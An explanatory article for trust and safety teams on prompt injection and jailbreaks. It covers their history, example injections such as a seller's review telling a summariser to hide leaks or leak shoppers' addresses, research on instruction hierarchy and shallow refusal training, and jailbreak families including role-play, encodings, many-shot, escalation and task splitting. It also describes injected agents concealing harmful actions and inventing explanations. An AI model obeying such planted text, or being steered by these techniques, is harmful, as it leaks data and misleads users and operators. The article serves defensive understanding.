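# Prompt injection, jailbreaks and red-teaming for trust and safety teams

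## What are prompt injection and jailbreaks, and why do they concern trust and safety teams?

Prompt injection and jailbreaks are two kinds of attack on products that use language models. In a jailbreak, a user phrases a request so that the model gives help its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions in text it should treat as data, such as a web page somebody wants summarised. Both attacks use ordinary language, so the attacker only needs a way to get text to the model, not a stolen password or a flaw in the code.

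Trust and safety teams write and enforce a service's rules against abuse, and handle the harm when people break them. Prompt injection and jailbreaks concern these teams because companies now offer language models to the public as chatbots, search tools, image generators and assistants that act for users. When one of these systems insults a customer or forwards somebody's private mail, the insult or the mail comes from the company's own product rather than from a member of the public.

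### What the model reads and writes

A language model only takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or fragments of images and sound) and produces more tokens. The software around it assembles its input and acts on its output.

When a visitor to a public library's website asks its chatbot about Sunday opening, the model receives more than the question. The input starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, such as to be polite and stick to library matters. The conversation so far and the new question come next, probably with a page about opening hours that the software has looked up. *Explaining prompt injection*, a trade-press account (Rijo, 2026), lists emails, product reviews and support tickets among the other things that products fetch in this way. The model receives all of it as one stream.

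Some of what the model writes goes to the visitor's screen. The rest follows a set format that the surrounding software treats as a request to run a tool, which is a program that does something like search the web or send an email. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, the tool's response joins the conversation as a new message and the model runs again on the longer text, repeating this process until it ends its turn. A model that takes actions through tools is called an agent. A deployed AI feature is the model together with the prompts, filters, data and tools through which a product offers it to the public, and two features built on the same model can carry very different risks.

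OpenAI also ranks the parts of the stream by authority. Its own rules outrank the developer's, and the developer's outrank the user's. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless someone higher in the ranking grants them some. (OpenAI uses "system" for its own messages and "developer" for the app builder's instructions, which are commonly called the system prompt.) OpenAI aims to train its models to follow this ranking, but nothing in the stream enforces it, and OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully follow the document.

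A harmless case from 2024 shows how a model can follow instructions in material that a product looks up. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), a running series of blog posts by Simon Willison, the programmer who named the attack, describes a demonstration chatbot that someone built to answer questions from the documentation for Willison's software. When asked for the meaning of life, it replied as a witty gerbil. The software's release notes included a sample command telling a model to pretend to be one. The chatbot's search always returned the passages most similar to the question, even if none were relevant, and in this case it returned the gerbil command. The model followed the command, although nobody had intended an attack.

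### What trust and safety teams do

The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), the field's membership body, explains in *What We Do* that trust and safety teams took shape because technology companies had to decide which content and behaviour they would accept. *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (Shulruff and Menking, 2026), a study based on interviews with 47 current and former practitioners, reports that most people in the field work in operations, policy, law, engineering and research rather than content moderation, which is what outsiders tend to picture. They work for marketplaces, dating apps and makers of smart-home devices as well as social networks. TSPA's *Trust & Safety Fundamentals*, part of its training curriculum, covers automated detection and requests from the police.

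Shulruff and Menking quote a definition of trust and safety as the study of how people abuse the internet to cause harm, "often using products the way they are designed to work". Jailbreaks and prompt injection both fit that description closely. A jailbreaker uses the ordinary text box, and someone can plant an instruction for a model by posting a product review.

For most of the field's history, the central question was whether a user's post could stay up. Sanctions (removal, a warning, suspension) fell on the user who posted it. Generative features change this because the platform's own product can produce harmful content. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Britain's online safety regulator, found these features already in gaming platforms, dating apps, search engines and social media sites. Its worked example is a social media platform that adds a chatbot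 able to generate images and audio, and expects children to use it. The platform has to find out whether the chatbot will generate pornography, preferably before children use it. Because there is no user post to review yet, the team must decide in advance what the product may produce, then test for ways it fails. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 also requires services to assess the risks of the generative functions it covers.

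Agents further expand the work of trust and safety teams because a moderator who can take down a post can't recall an email that an agent has already sent. OpenAI singles out sending email and deleting files as tool actions that may be difficult or impossible to undo.

### Who attacks whom

The simplest way to tell the two attacks apart is by whom the attacker is working against. In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer's rules, whereas in a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user or the operator (the company running the feature). *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study of defences by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, draws nearly the same distinction. It adds that jailbreaks usually aim at content harmful to the public, while prompt injections harm particular users, such as by leaking their data or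 deleting their files.

Suppose a supermarket puts a recipe chatbot on its website and tells it never to write insults. A customer keeps prompting it until it writes a rude limerick about the supermarket, then posts a screenshot. The customer is delighted with the result, which embarrasses the supermarket. The trust and safety team will probably find out within hours because the customer wanted people to see it. The conversation is logged under the customer's account, so the team can identify the person responsible if it wants to impose a sanction.

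*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, illustrates prompt injection with a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains a line, invisible to a human reader, that tells the model to approve the application. The recruiter sees a favourable score and invites the candidate to an interview. This harms the employer and the applicant who would otherwise have had the interview, but neither would know to complain. If anyone notices, it will probably be an engineer or a security analyst reading logs. David C recommends recording the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls to help detect attacks, since attackers usually need several tries and the failed ones leave traces. A trust and safety team that works only from user reports may never hear of the case. If it does trace the odd behaviour to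 an account, that account will be the recruiter's, so the usual sanction would punish the victim.

Some attacks are hard to classify as either prompt injection or a jailbreak. For example, a translation app places whatever the user types after an instruction to translate it. If the user types an order and the model obeys, text meant as data has worked as an instruction. That is prompt injection, even though the person typing is the app's own user and the attack works only against the operator. It fits the definition in Willison's March 2024 post, which depends on whether the application joins trusted text to untrusted text. It fits poorly with the wording of Nasr and colleagues, in which a bad actor subverts what the user intended. A single attack can also be both prompt injection and a jailbreak. Many products keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, so a user who overrides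 the system prompt may unlock forbidden help.

Official catalogues do not keep the terms apart either. *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, a page from the security vendor Pillar Security, points out that two widely used lists class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. One comes from OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software vulnerabilities, and the other is MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The grouping has some logic, since both attacks steer a model with crafted text, but it causes trouble when someone is buying a defence. Willison warns that a detector trained on jailbreaks may stop a disguised request for a dangerous recipe but let through an email asking the assistant to forward the latest sales figures. The email contains nothing offensive and is an attack because of who wrote it.

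Willison also argues that prompt injection is far more serious than jailbreaking. In the March 2024 post, he describes the most common risk from jailbreaking as a "screenshot attack" on a company's reputation. His ranking is hard to dispute for an assistant with access to somebody's mailbox, but it is less convincing for image generators. Ofcom reported four months later that people had already used generative AI to make child sexual abuse material, deepfake adverts and synthetic terrorist content. Some of that material may not have come from jailbroken products, because some models have few safeguards to break. But when a jailbreak does produce a sexual image of a real person, the image harms that person rather than the user or the company, and a trust and safety team would not treat it as a public relations problem.

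### From spam filters to prompts

Attacks on systems that learn from data are older than language models. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of adversarial machine learning, traces the field's first papers to 2004. That year Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after Lowd and Meek, studied spam filters that classify an email by adding up the weights of its words. They found that a few well-chosen changes could get a message past the filter while keeping it readable. Spammers and filter makers kept adapting to each other, a pattern that anyone who has run a moderation queue will recognise. Spammers misspelt suspicious words and padded their messages with harmless ones. In 2005 they moved the text into attached images. Filter makers responded with fingerprints of known spam images and software that reads text in images, so spammers added noise to the images.

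Adversarial attacks on machine learning drew much wider attention from 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to see could make an image-recognition network misidentify a picture. Nasr and colleagues regard jailbreaks and prompt injections as instances of the same problem. The damage has grown, because an attacker who fools a model that follows instructions can set it a different task, whereas fooling a spam filter only produces a wrong label. Simple algorithms did better than any human attacker against image classifiers, but Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that human experts still routinely beat automated methods against language models. Attackers don't have to be experts, however. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022), an early academic treatment, showed that simple handwritten inputs could divert OpenAI's GPT-3 from its task or make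 it reveal its prompt.

The attack had been named about two months earlier. The first known report was a private one from the startup Preamble, whose *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) records that the company emailed OpenAI on 3 May 2022 about a weakness it had found while using GPT-3 for classification, and that OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, credits the report to Jon Cefalu. Preamble called the attack "command injection", according to Rijo, and kept the matter private until 22 September.

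Riley Goodside, a data scientist, had meanwhile made the weakness public on Twitter. He asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence that told it to ignore the request and write something mocking, and it wrote the mocking phrase. On 12 September, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Willison's post places Goodside's tweet a day earlier, but the copy in the AI Incident Database's *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) is dated 12 September, probably because of time zones. The term "jailbreak" was borrowed from phone owners, who had used it for years to mean removing a manufacturer's restrictions.

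The first public embarrassment followed within days. A recruitment startup had connected GPT-3 to a Twitter account that replied to posts about remote work, and The Decoder reported that users could redirect it with the same trick. Willison records a reply in which the bot threatened to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. Although it was a joke, a company's account had published a threat of violence, which is the kind of content trust and safety teams handle. By 16 September, Willison (2022) was writing in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, "I have no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection!"

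In all these cases the attacker wrote to the model directly. According to Rijo, Kai Greshake and five co-authors showed in February 2023 that an attacker could also compromise an application without interacting with it directly, by planting instructions in material it would later retrieve. This is indirect prompt injection, and the hidden line in the CV is an example. As late as October 2025, when OpenAI launched a browser with a built-in agent, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" in a post that Willison reproduces.

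### Common features, likely attackers and likely harms

What an attack can do depends on the feature built around the model. Willison points out that if a summariser runs in a browser signed in to the user's bank or email, the user could lose money or private data by asking it to summarise a Reddit post. A moderation assistant reads text written by the people it moderates, so a poster can tell the model to mark a harmful message as harmless, as a comment from Preamble on the newsletter Latent Space describes. Most features have more than one possible attacker, and the table gives the most likely one for each.

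| Feature | Likely attacker | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | The user, who wants forbidden help or an embarrassing screenshot | Dangerous advice or offensive text under the company's name |
| Summariser | Whoever wrote the page, email or review | A slanted or false summary; leaked data if the tool can reach private accounts |
| Image generator | The user | Sexual or deceptive images of people who may never have used the product |
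| Moderation assistant | The author of the post under review | Abusive material stays up and other users see it |
| Agent | Whoever wrote the material it reads while working | Emails, payments or deletions in the user's name that the user never asked for |

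## Why does a model obey instructions hidden in what it reads?

A language model receives its instructions and everything else it reads in the same stream of tokens. Only training inclines it to act on some parts of that stream and treat the rest as information. Even when that inclination is strong, the model can still follow other text that sufficiently resembles an instruction.

Suppose an online shop uses a model to summarise the customer reviews for each product. One kettle has forty reviews, and several buyers complain that the lid leaks. In the fortieth review, the kettle's seller poses as a customer, praises the colour, and then asks whatever program is summarising the reviews to leave out the leaks.

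### One sequence of tokens

When a shopper opens the page, the shop's software places the reviews after an instruction to summarise them. The model converts every token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of calculation, which adjust each token's numbers based on the tokens before it. It then outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again until the summary is complete.

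The seller's sentence enters this calculation the same way as the shop's instruction. If it makes a summary that omits the leaks more likely, shoppers will probably get one. The software doesn't crash or log an error. David C writes that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'", with no built-in distinction between data and instructions.

The shop can't solve this by deleting every command from the reviews, because honest reviews often contain them too. Buyers tell each other to descale the kettle before first use, and a good summary would pass that on. The seller's sentence is different because it addresses the model instead of other buyers, and the shop wouldn't want the model to follow it. The model has to infer both from the text.

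Most products mark where each part of the input begins. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces these markers to a formatting trick. Early language models continued whatever text they received, so a model given an arithmetic problem might reply with another problem. Users got answers by laying out the prompt as a script, with one line for the user and an empty one for the assistant. Developers later replaced the script's labels with special tokens that the provider's software inserts and users can't type. They also added more roles, including one for the output of tools. But a role marker is still a token in the sequence, and it affects the model only because training paired it with certain kinds of text and certain ways of responding.

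Ye and colleagues measured how much the markers contribute. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five different roles, then trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied it to real conversations in four models. When they wrapped users' text in the markers for tool output, the classifier still gave it a 76% to 88% probability of being user text and at most a 20% probability of being tool output. The models' internal activity reflected how the text sounded far more than how the software had labelled it.

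This seems to affect behaviour too. In another test, Ye and colleagues tried 1,000 times to get an agent to leak a file, keeping the planted command the same and varying only the text around it. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least as user text and 70% when it registered most. The four models are mid-sized, so the figures may not carry over to the largest commercial ones. The same method may explain why long system prompts lose force. Tokens registered less as system text the further they were from the start, and inserting new system markers made no difference.

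Some developers add their own boundary by putting the untrusted text between brackets and telling the model to ignore any instructions inside. But the brackets are also text, so an attacker who works out which ones the developer uses can imitate them. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, proposed choosing the boundary at random for each request from a list of *n*. An attacker then guesses correctly with probability 1/*n*. If an attack with a wrong guess still works with probability *p*, the overall chance of success is 1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*p*. With 100 boundaries and a *p* of 5%, that is 5.95%. A longer list shrinks the first term but doesn't change *p*. An attack with a wrong guess can still work because the model reads everything inside the boundary.

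### Teaching a model whose instructions count

The main remedy inside the model is instruction-hierarchy training, which teaches a model to follow a ranking of instructions like the one in OpenAI's *Model Spec*. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), which compared existing models to a computer that runs every program with full control of the machine.

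"The Instruction Hierarchy" trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example. In the first, compatible instructions, such as separate requests for a poem, for Spanish and for 20 lines, were placed at different ranks, and the model was trained to follow them all. In the second, a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher one, and the model was trained to answer as if it had never seen the lower one. A model that ignored all low-ranked instructions would be safer but useless as a chatbot, since a car-sales assistant, for example, should switch to Spanish when a customer asks.

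Summarising is a simpler case. Wallace and colleagues argue that nothing in the text to be summarised should count as an instruction. They also advise developers to put the task in the system message and the text in a separate message, because many summarisers join the two, which removes the markers the model has learned to use.

OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the ranking as a process of elimination that starts from every possible response. The highest-ranked instruction rules out the responses that break it, and each lower-ranked instruction rules out more. If an instruction would leave no responses, the model should ignore it. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a maths tutor whose developer tells it not to give away answers. When a pupil asks for just the answer, no response satisfies both instructions,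 so the tutor should offer a hint instead.

Applied literally, this rule would not protect the kettle summary. The shop asked for a summary and the seller asked for one that doesn't mention leaks, so the model could satisfy both by leaving the leaks out. The protection has to come from the *Model Spec*'s default that fetched text has no authority, whether or not it conflicts with other instructions.

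To train the model, Guo and colleagues had a second model write a message meant to make the first one break a higher-ranked instruction, then test and revise the message. The model in training then answered several times. A short program checked each answer, and the training made answers that passed more likely. This raised the share of attacks that GPT-5 Mini resisted from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal prompt injection test, a static test that replays a fixed list of attacks.

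The company also paid 127 people to attack the model and let them revise their attempts. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it. Their success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. That is a large improvement, but a 0.4% success rate is still a risk when an attacker can post as many reviews as the shop will accept.

The training has this limit because it changes how probable each response is, and no step in the model's calculation discards text from an untrusted source. An attacker can keep searching for wording that the training handled badly. When Guo and colleagues froze the trained model and used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against it, the attacker's success rate gradually rose. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had saturated common robustness tests, while its previous models were still highly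 vulnerable to a stronger automated attacker.

Ye and colleagues believe that models resist injection mainly by memorising what attacks look like. That claim seems too strong for the model Guo and colleagues trained, which also improved on attacks and tasks that were not in its training. Still, the human testers' results show that what it learned does not cover every case.

Protection also varies greatly between models. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on a fixed set of conflicting instructions. On average, the models upheld system instructions against users in 84.6% of cases, but upheld users' requirements against text in tool output in only 69.6%. Scores on tool output ranged from 5.4% for a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 to 100% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A detailed warning in the system prompt raised the tool-output average to 76.2% but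 hardly changed the Qwen model's score.

Resistance also depended on the kind of request. Models resisted planted requests to disclose information 80.3% of the time, but resisted requests to misreport what a source said only 45.4% of the time. The kettle seller's request is close to the second kind, so a shop that has tested its summariser only for data leaks may have missed its greater weakness.

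### Direct and indirect injection

Researchers first studied direct injection, in which the attacker types into the application. Perez and Ribeiro's two attacks on GPT-3 were direct injections. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) uses the terms goal hijacking, for diverting the model from its task, and prompt leaking, for making it reveal its prompt. In both, the attacker needs access to the input box and sees the result immediately.

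Indirect injection, in which the application fetches the planted text itself, can happen in several ways. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) reports that Bing Chat's sidebar in the Edge browser could follow invisible text on the web page a user had open. An attacker can also email the text to someone whose assistant reads incoming mail, or get a user to copy it from a website and paste it into a chatbot.

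The kettle review is an indirect injection. A direct attacker usually affects one conversation at a time, but the seller's review can affect every shopper who opens the page. The seller can't see the shop's system prompt and may not know which model it uses, so the attack is harder to tailor, though the seller can try again just by posting another review.

Attackers can plant text anywhere that feeds the model's input, often in places people don't think of as text. Greshake and colleagues hid instructions in an image. Rijo describes work by the browser company Brave in which instructions in a screenshot reached an agent that had never processed the page's text. Rijo also covers StakeBench, a test of shopping agents published in June 2026. In that test, altering only a product's image raised the rate at which an agent chose it from 10% to 76.67%. A filter that checks only the words on a page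 would miss all of these attacks.

Stored memory lets an injection outlast the conversation that introduced it. Many assistants save notes about a user and add them to later conversations. If planted text gets into those notes, it comes back as part of the assistant's own records, with no sign that it came from a stranger's web page. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that an agent can go on acting on a corrupted memory long after the original source has gone. Besides deleting the seller's review, the team would then have to find what the model had saved from it.

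Tool descriptions are even riskier. Before a model can use a tool, it needs a written description of what the tool does and when to call it. Wallace and colleagues place these descriptions in the system message, which ranks highest. If the shop connects its assistant to an outside delivery tracker, the tracker's supplier may write the description that the model reads alongside the shop's own rules. Someone who controls that description can influence the model before any customer types anything, even if the tool works correctly.

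### What the tool can reach

So far, the kettle summariser can only write a paragraph, so the worst the seller can do is make that paragraph misleading. This would lead some shoppers to waste money on a leaky kettle and would harm honest competitors.

Suppose the shop personalises the summaries by letting the model read each shopper's past orders and delivery address. A planted review could now include an instruction to reveal the address. If the model followed it, the address would appear in a summary on the shopper's own screen, which would be alarming but would reveal nothing to the seller.

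Then the shop adds a tool that lets the model send product questions to sellers. An attacker could now plant a review that contains an instruction to include the shopper's address in a message to the seller. The attack takes no more skill than before, and the model is no easier to fool. But after two reasonable product decisions, an attack that could slant a summary can now also collect shoppers' addresses.

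In June 2025, Simon Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination of exposure to untrusted content, access to private data and the ability to communicate externally. An email assistant usually has all three from the start, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. It reads messages from strangers, can search the inbox and can send mail. Data can also leave inside the address of an image that the app loads automatically, as Rijo notes, so a product team that counts only messaging tools may undercount the ways data can leave.

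It is better to examine this combination than the wording of attacks, because a product's data sources and tools make a finite list that the company controls. A list of forbidden phrases will always be incomplete, since there are endless ways to phrase a request. A trust and safety reviewer who doesn't know a single attack can still ask of any new feature who can write the content it reads, what private information it can see and where it can send data.

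Under Meta's "rule of two", an agent may have no more than two of the three properties in a session unless a human approves its actions. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to OWASP, considers the rule helpful for limiting damage, but says research has already shown attacks working with only two of the properties (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). That makes sense, because an agent that can't send anything out can still delete a file or change a booking.

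### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack that has a reliable fix. Suppose the kettle shop has a page where customers look up an order by number. A badly written program pastes whatever the customer types into a command in SQL, the language used to query databases. If the customer types a fragment of SQL, the database runs it, because it receives a single string with nothing to mark which part the programmer wrote.

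A parameterised query avoids this by sending the command and the customer's text separately. The command contains a gap for the text, and the database works out what the command does before filling the gap, so the text can only be a value to look up. If someone types SQL into the box, the database searches for an order with that SQL as its number.

A language model has no stage at which it fixes the command before processing the data. A database can look up an order number without interpreting it, but a language model has to interpret the reviews to summarise them.

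Researchers have tried to build a separation between instructions and data into the model. *ASIDE* (2025) gives each token one numerical representation when it belongs to an instruction and rotates that representation by a fixed amount when it belongs to data. The surrounding software decides which is which, so an attacker can't change the label by imitating a user's style. But the later layers still have to learn to treat the two differently. The method therefore marks data more firmly, but it can't guarantee that the model will never follow instructions in the data, whereas a parameterised query guarantees that a database won't run data as a command.

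In a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads security staff to expect a complete fix. David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that has special access and is tricked into using it for someone who lacks that access. The kettle summariser becomes one as soon as it can read addresses and message sellers. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does. A product for which the remaining risk is too high may be a poor use for a model.

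That judgement about the model does not rule out using ordinary software around it to enforce firm limits on what it can reach. According to the post, SQL injection peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them, and safe methods became the default only after a decade of breaches. David C fears that companies now adding models to their products will repeat the pattern.

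### When the answer looks normal

A successful injection can leave the model's answer looking normal. In the last version of the kettle shop, the model could send a shopper's address to the seller and then write a fair summary of all forty reviews, including the reports of leaking kettles, so the shopper would have no reason to complain.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a public competition in which part of the attacker's task was to hide the attack from the user, which they call concealment. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text planted in a marketing email gets the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The user sees nothing wrong with the summary and misses the deadline. No data leaves the mailbox, so a safeguard that only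 monitors outgoing messages would miss this attack.

A model can conceal a harmful action because it both takes the action and reports on it. When it writes its final answer, the planted text is still in its input and can shape the report just as it shaped the action. Asking the model what it did is therefore a poor check. Dziemian and colleagues warn that a compromised model may even invent a plausible explanation for a harmful action.

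The software that runs the tools can keep a more reliable record, because it logs each call regardless of what the model writes afterwards. Most agent products already show users some history of this kind, but Dziemian and colleagues consider it too long and complicated for people to check in practice. An investigator who reads only the conversation the user saw could conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

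## Why do models trained to refuse still give harmful help?

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on examples, much as they teach it to rank instructions. Refusing is therefore a learned tendency, and no line of code enforces it. A jailbreak succeeds when it puts a request in a form where that tendency is weak.

A newspaper might want its crossword chatbot to give hints but never answers, because the paper sells the answers over a premium phone line. It trains the chatbot to refuse requests for answers, and readers immediately start looking for ways around the refusal.

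### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to continue text by training on an enormous amount of it. At this stage it has no tendency to withhold anything, so if given a crossword clue, it might supply the answer.

The developer then trains the model on example conversations. For the newspaper, people would write many requests for answers, each followed by a polite refusal and a hint. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its calculations, to make those replies more probable. Next the model produces its own replies, people or another model score them, and further training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) describes this mixture of imitation and scoring as the usual basis of a model's safety.

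The newspaper could also add ordinary software that searches every reply for today's answers and blocks any match. That rule would apply however the reader phrased the question. The model's refusal is only a probable continuation of a particular conversation, and different wording can make a different continuation probable. The software that runs the model also usually picks each token partly at random, so the same question may get a refusal nine times and an answer the tenth.

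### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Most explanations of jailbreaks go back to Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's *Jailbroken* (2023), which proposed two causes.

One reason is competing objectives. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and staying safe, and some requests bring these aims into conflict. Suppose a reader asks the crossword chatbot for a story in which a retired colonel fills in 14 across. Writing the full story gives away the word, but refusing means turning down a kind of request that is normally fine. Which the model does depends on how strongly training favoured each kind of reply to similarly worded requests.

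Wei and colleagues tested the idea by giving GPT-4 harmful requests with added instructions that made an ordinary refusal hard to write. It gave harmful help in 25% of cases, compared with 3% for the plain requests. When they reversed the added instructions, it gave no harmful help, so the extra text alone could not explain the result.

The other cause is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from far more varied text than its developer uses for safety training, so it can carry out requests in forms that no refusal example resembled. If every refusal in the crossword chatbot's training was in English, a reader who asks in Welsh might get the answer. When Wei and colleagues wrote harmful requests in a standard computer encoding, GPT-4 could read them and gave harmful help 34% of the time. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them.

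That comparison led Wei and colleagues to doubt that larger models would solve the problem. Safety training has to cover the new kinds of input that come with new abilities, and the conflict between objectives comes from what training rewards, which doesn't change with size. Training against known attacks also had limits. Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play, resisted every role-play attack in the study and even refused a harmless question in the same framing. But for each of 32 harmful requests, at least one other method got an answer.

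Wei and colleagues had only indirect evidence for the two causes because they could not see how the companies had trained the models, which are now long out of date. Later work has mostly adopted their explanation. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) extends it to models that read images. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested whether techniques that a model resists individually can succeed in combination, and reports support for mismatched generalisation. But *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a hypothesis and says the reasons for failure are not well enough understood. Almost any successful jailbreak can fit one cause or the other after the fact, so the explanation is more useful for classifying attacks than for predicting which will work.

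### Refusals in the first few words

Qi and colleagues found a more specific weakness, which they call shallow safety alignment. When they sent 330 harmful requests to a chat version of Meta's Llama 2, 96% of its replies began with one of two stock refusal phrases. The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests. When they started its replies with a stock refusal, that share fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The model had already learned from ordinary writing that text that opens like a refusal usually continues like one.

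Safety training can therefore score well by changing little more than a reply's opening words. Qi and colleagues tested for this by comparing, token by token, how models with and without safety training predicted harmful answers. They measured the difference using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all possible next tokens, where *p* is a token's probability in the safety-trained model and *q* its probability in the other. It is zero when the two models agree. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, so safety training had little influence on the rest of a reply once it had begun without a refusal. When the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer themselves, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to more than half as they made the opening longer.

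Models trained to refuse can still give harmful help partly because their training examples don't show a chatbot starting a harmful answer and then refusing to finish it. Scoring the model's answers during training doesn't fill this gap, because a model that always opens with a refusal almost never starts a harmful answer and so is rarely penalised for finishing one. Qi and colleagues added examples that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made their model more resistant to several common attacks.

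*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, but other research has changed what that means. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the marker that normally opens a model's turn partway through a harmful answer, then examined the model's internal activity at that point. The further the answer had gone, the more clearly the activity distinguished it from a harmless one. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews work by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate internal signals for harmfulness and for refusal. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the signal of harm remains. The failure then lies in the link between that signal and the reply, which mismatched generalisation alone would not explain.

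Some developers of defences are trying to strengthen this link. The model in *ShallowDefend* writes an assessment of the request and a decision before it replies, so that safety depends less on a stock opening phrase. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on three fairly small models and found that training on reasons for a safety decision consistently changed how refusal worked inside them. No method met all three of the study's goals: refusal that didn't depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that developers could correct with small edits.

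### The main families of jailbreak

Researchers have published hundreds of jailbreaks, but most belong to a few families. Many combine techniques from more than one.

Role-play and fictional framing rely on competing objectives. A model learns to stay in character and to write what a story needs, which can conflict with its training to refuse. A story may call for a villain to explain a harmful plan, for example. A developer who trains this tendency away makes the model less useful to novelists and game designers who write villains.

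Attacks that use unusual languages or encodings exploit mismatched generalisation, since the model can read the request but has seen few examples of refusing requests in that form. They fail on some weaker models, which can't understand the disguised request. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes translation attacks as a bet that a model recognises harm less well in languages for which it had little training text.

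Models can pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt, and attackers exploit this ability. A user who shows a model several product descriptions in a house style will usually get another in that style. In many-shot jailbreaking, the examples are conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and the model continues the pattern. The long inputs that let people summarise whole books also make room for more of these examples, which helps the attack.

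Gradual escalation spreads a harmful request over a conversation. Each message goes only a little further than the last, and by the time the harmful part arrives, the model's own earlier replies make compliance a natural continuation. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports Cisco's tests of 15 commercial models without the filters that products add. Single prompts succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time, depending on the model, and attacks over several turns succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time. The longer attacks also included role-play and other strategies, so escalation alone can't explain the difference. Against three Amazon models, the longer attacks succeeded less often than single prompts.

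Splitting a harmful project into parts hides its purpose, because a model can only judge what it is shown and each part may be unremarkable. A safeguard that reads one request at a time is therefore unlikely to catch it. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 study by Cisco's threat-research group Talos, examined prompt logs from attackers' own machines and found that criminals spread risky work over separate sessions and files. The logs contained no sophisticated encoding, and an unverified claim to own the target system was often enough to get the model's help. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) describes one group that divided its work among more than a dozen agents, none of which had the full objective.

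Automated search relies on refusal being a matter of probability. A program tries many variations of a prompt and keeps those that bring the model closer to answering. Some programs use the model's internal calculations to find strings of characters that make a refusal unlikely, and others have a second language model write and revise the prompts. Many of the character-string searches aim only to make the model start its reply by complying, and Qi and colleagues regard this as directly exploiting shallow training. Nasr and colleagues consider methods based on internal calculations still unreliable and prefer searches that work directly on the wording.

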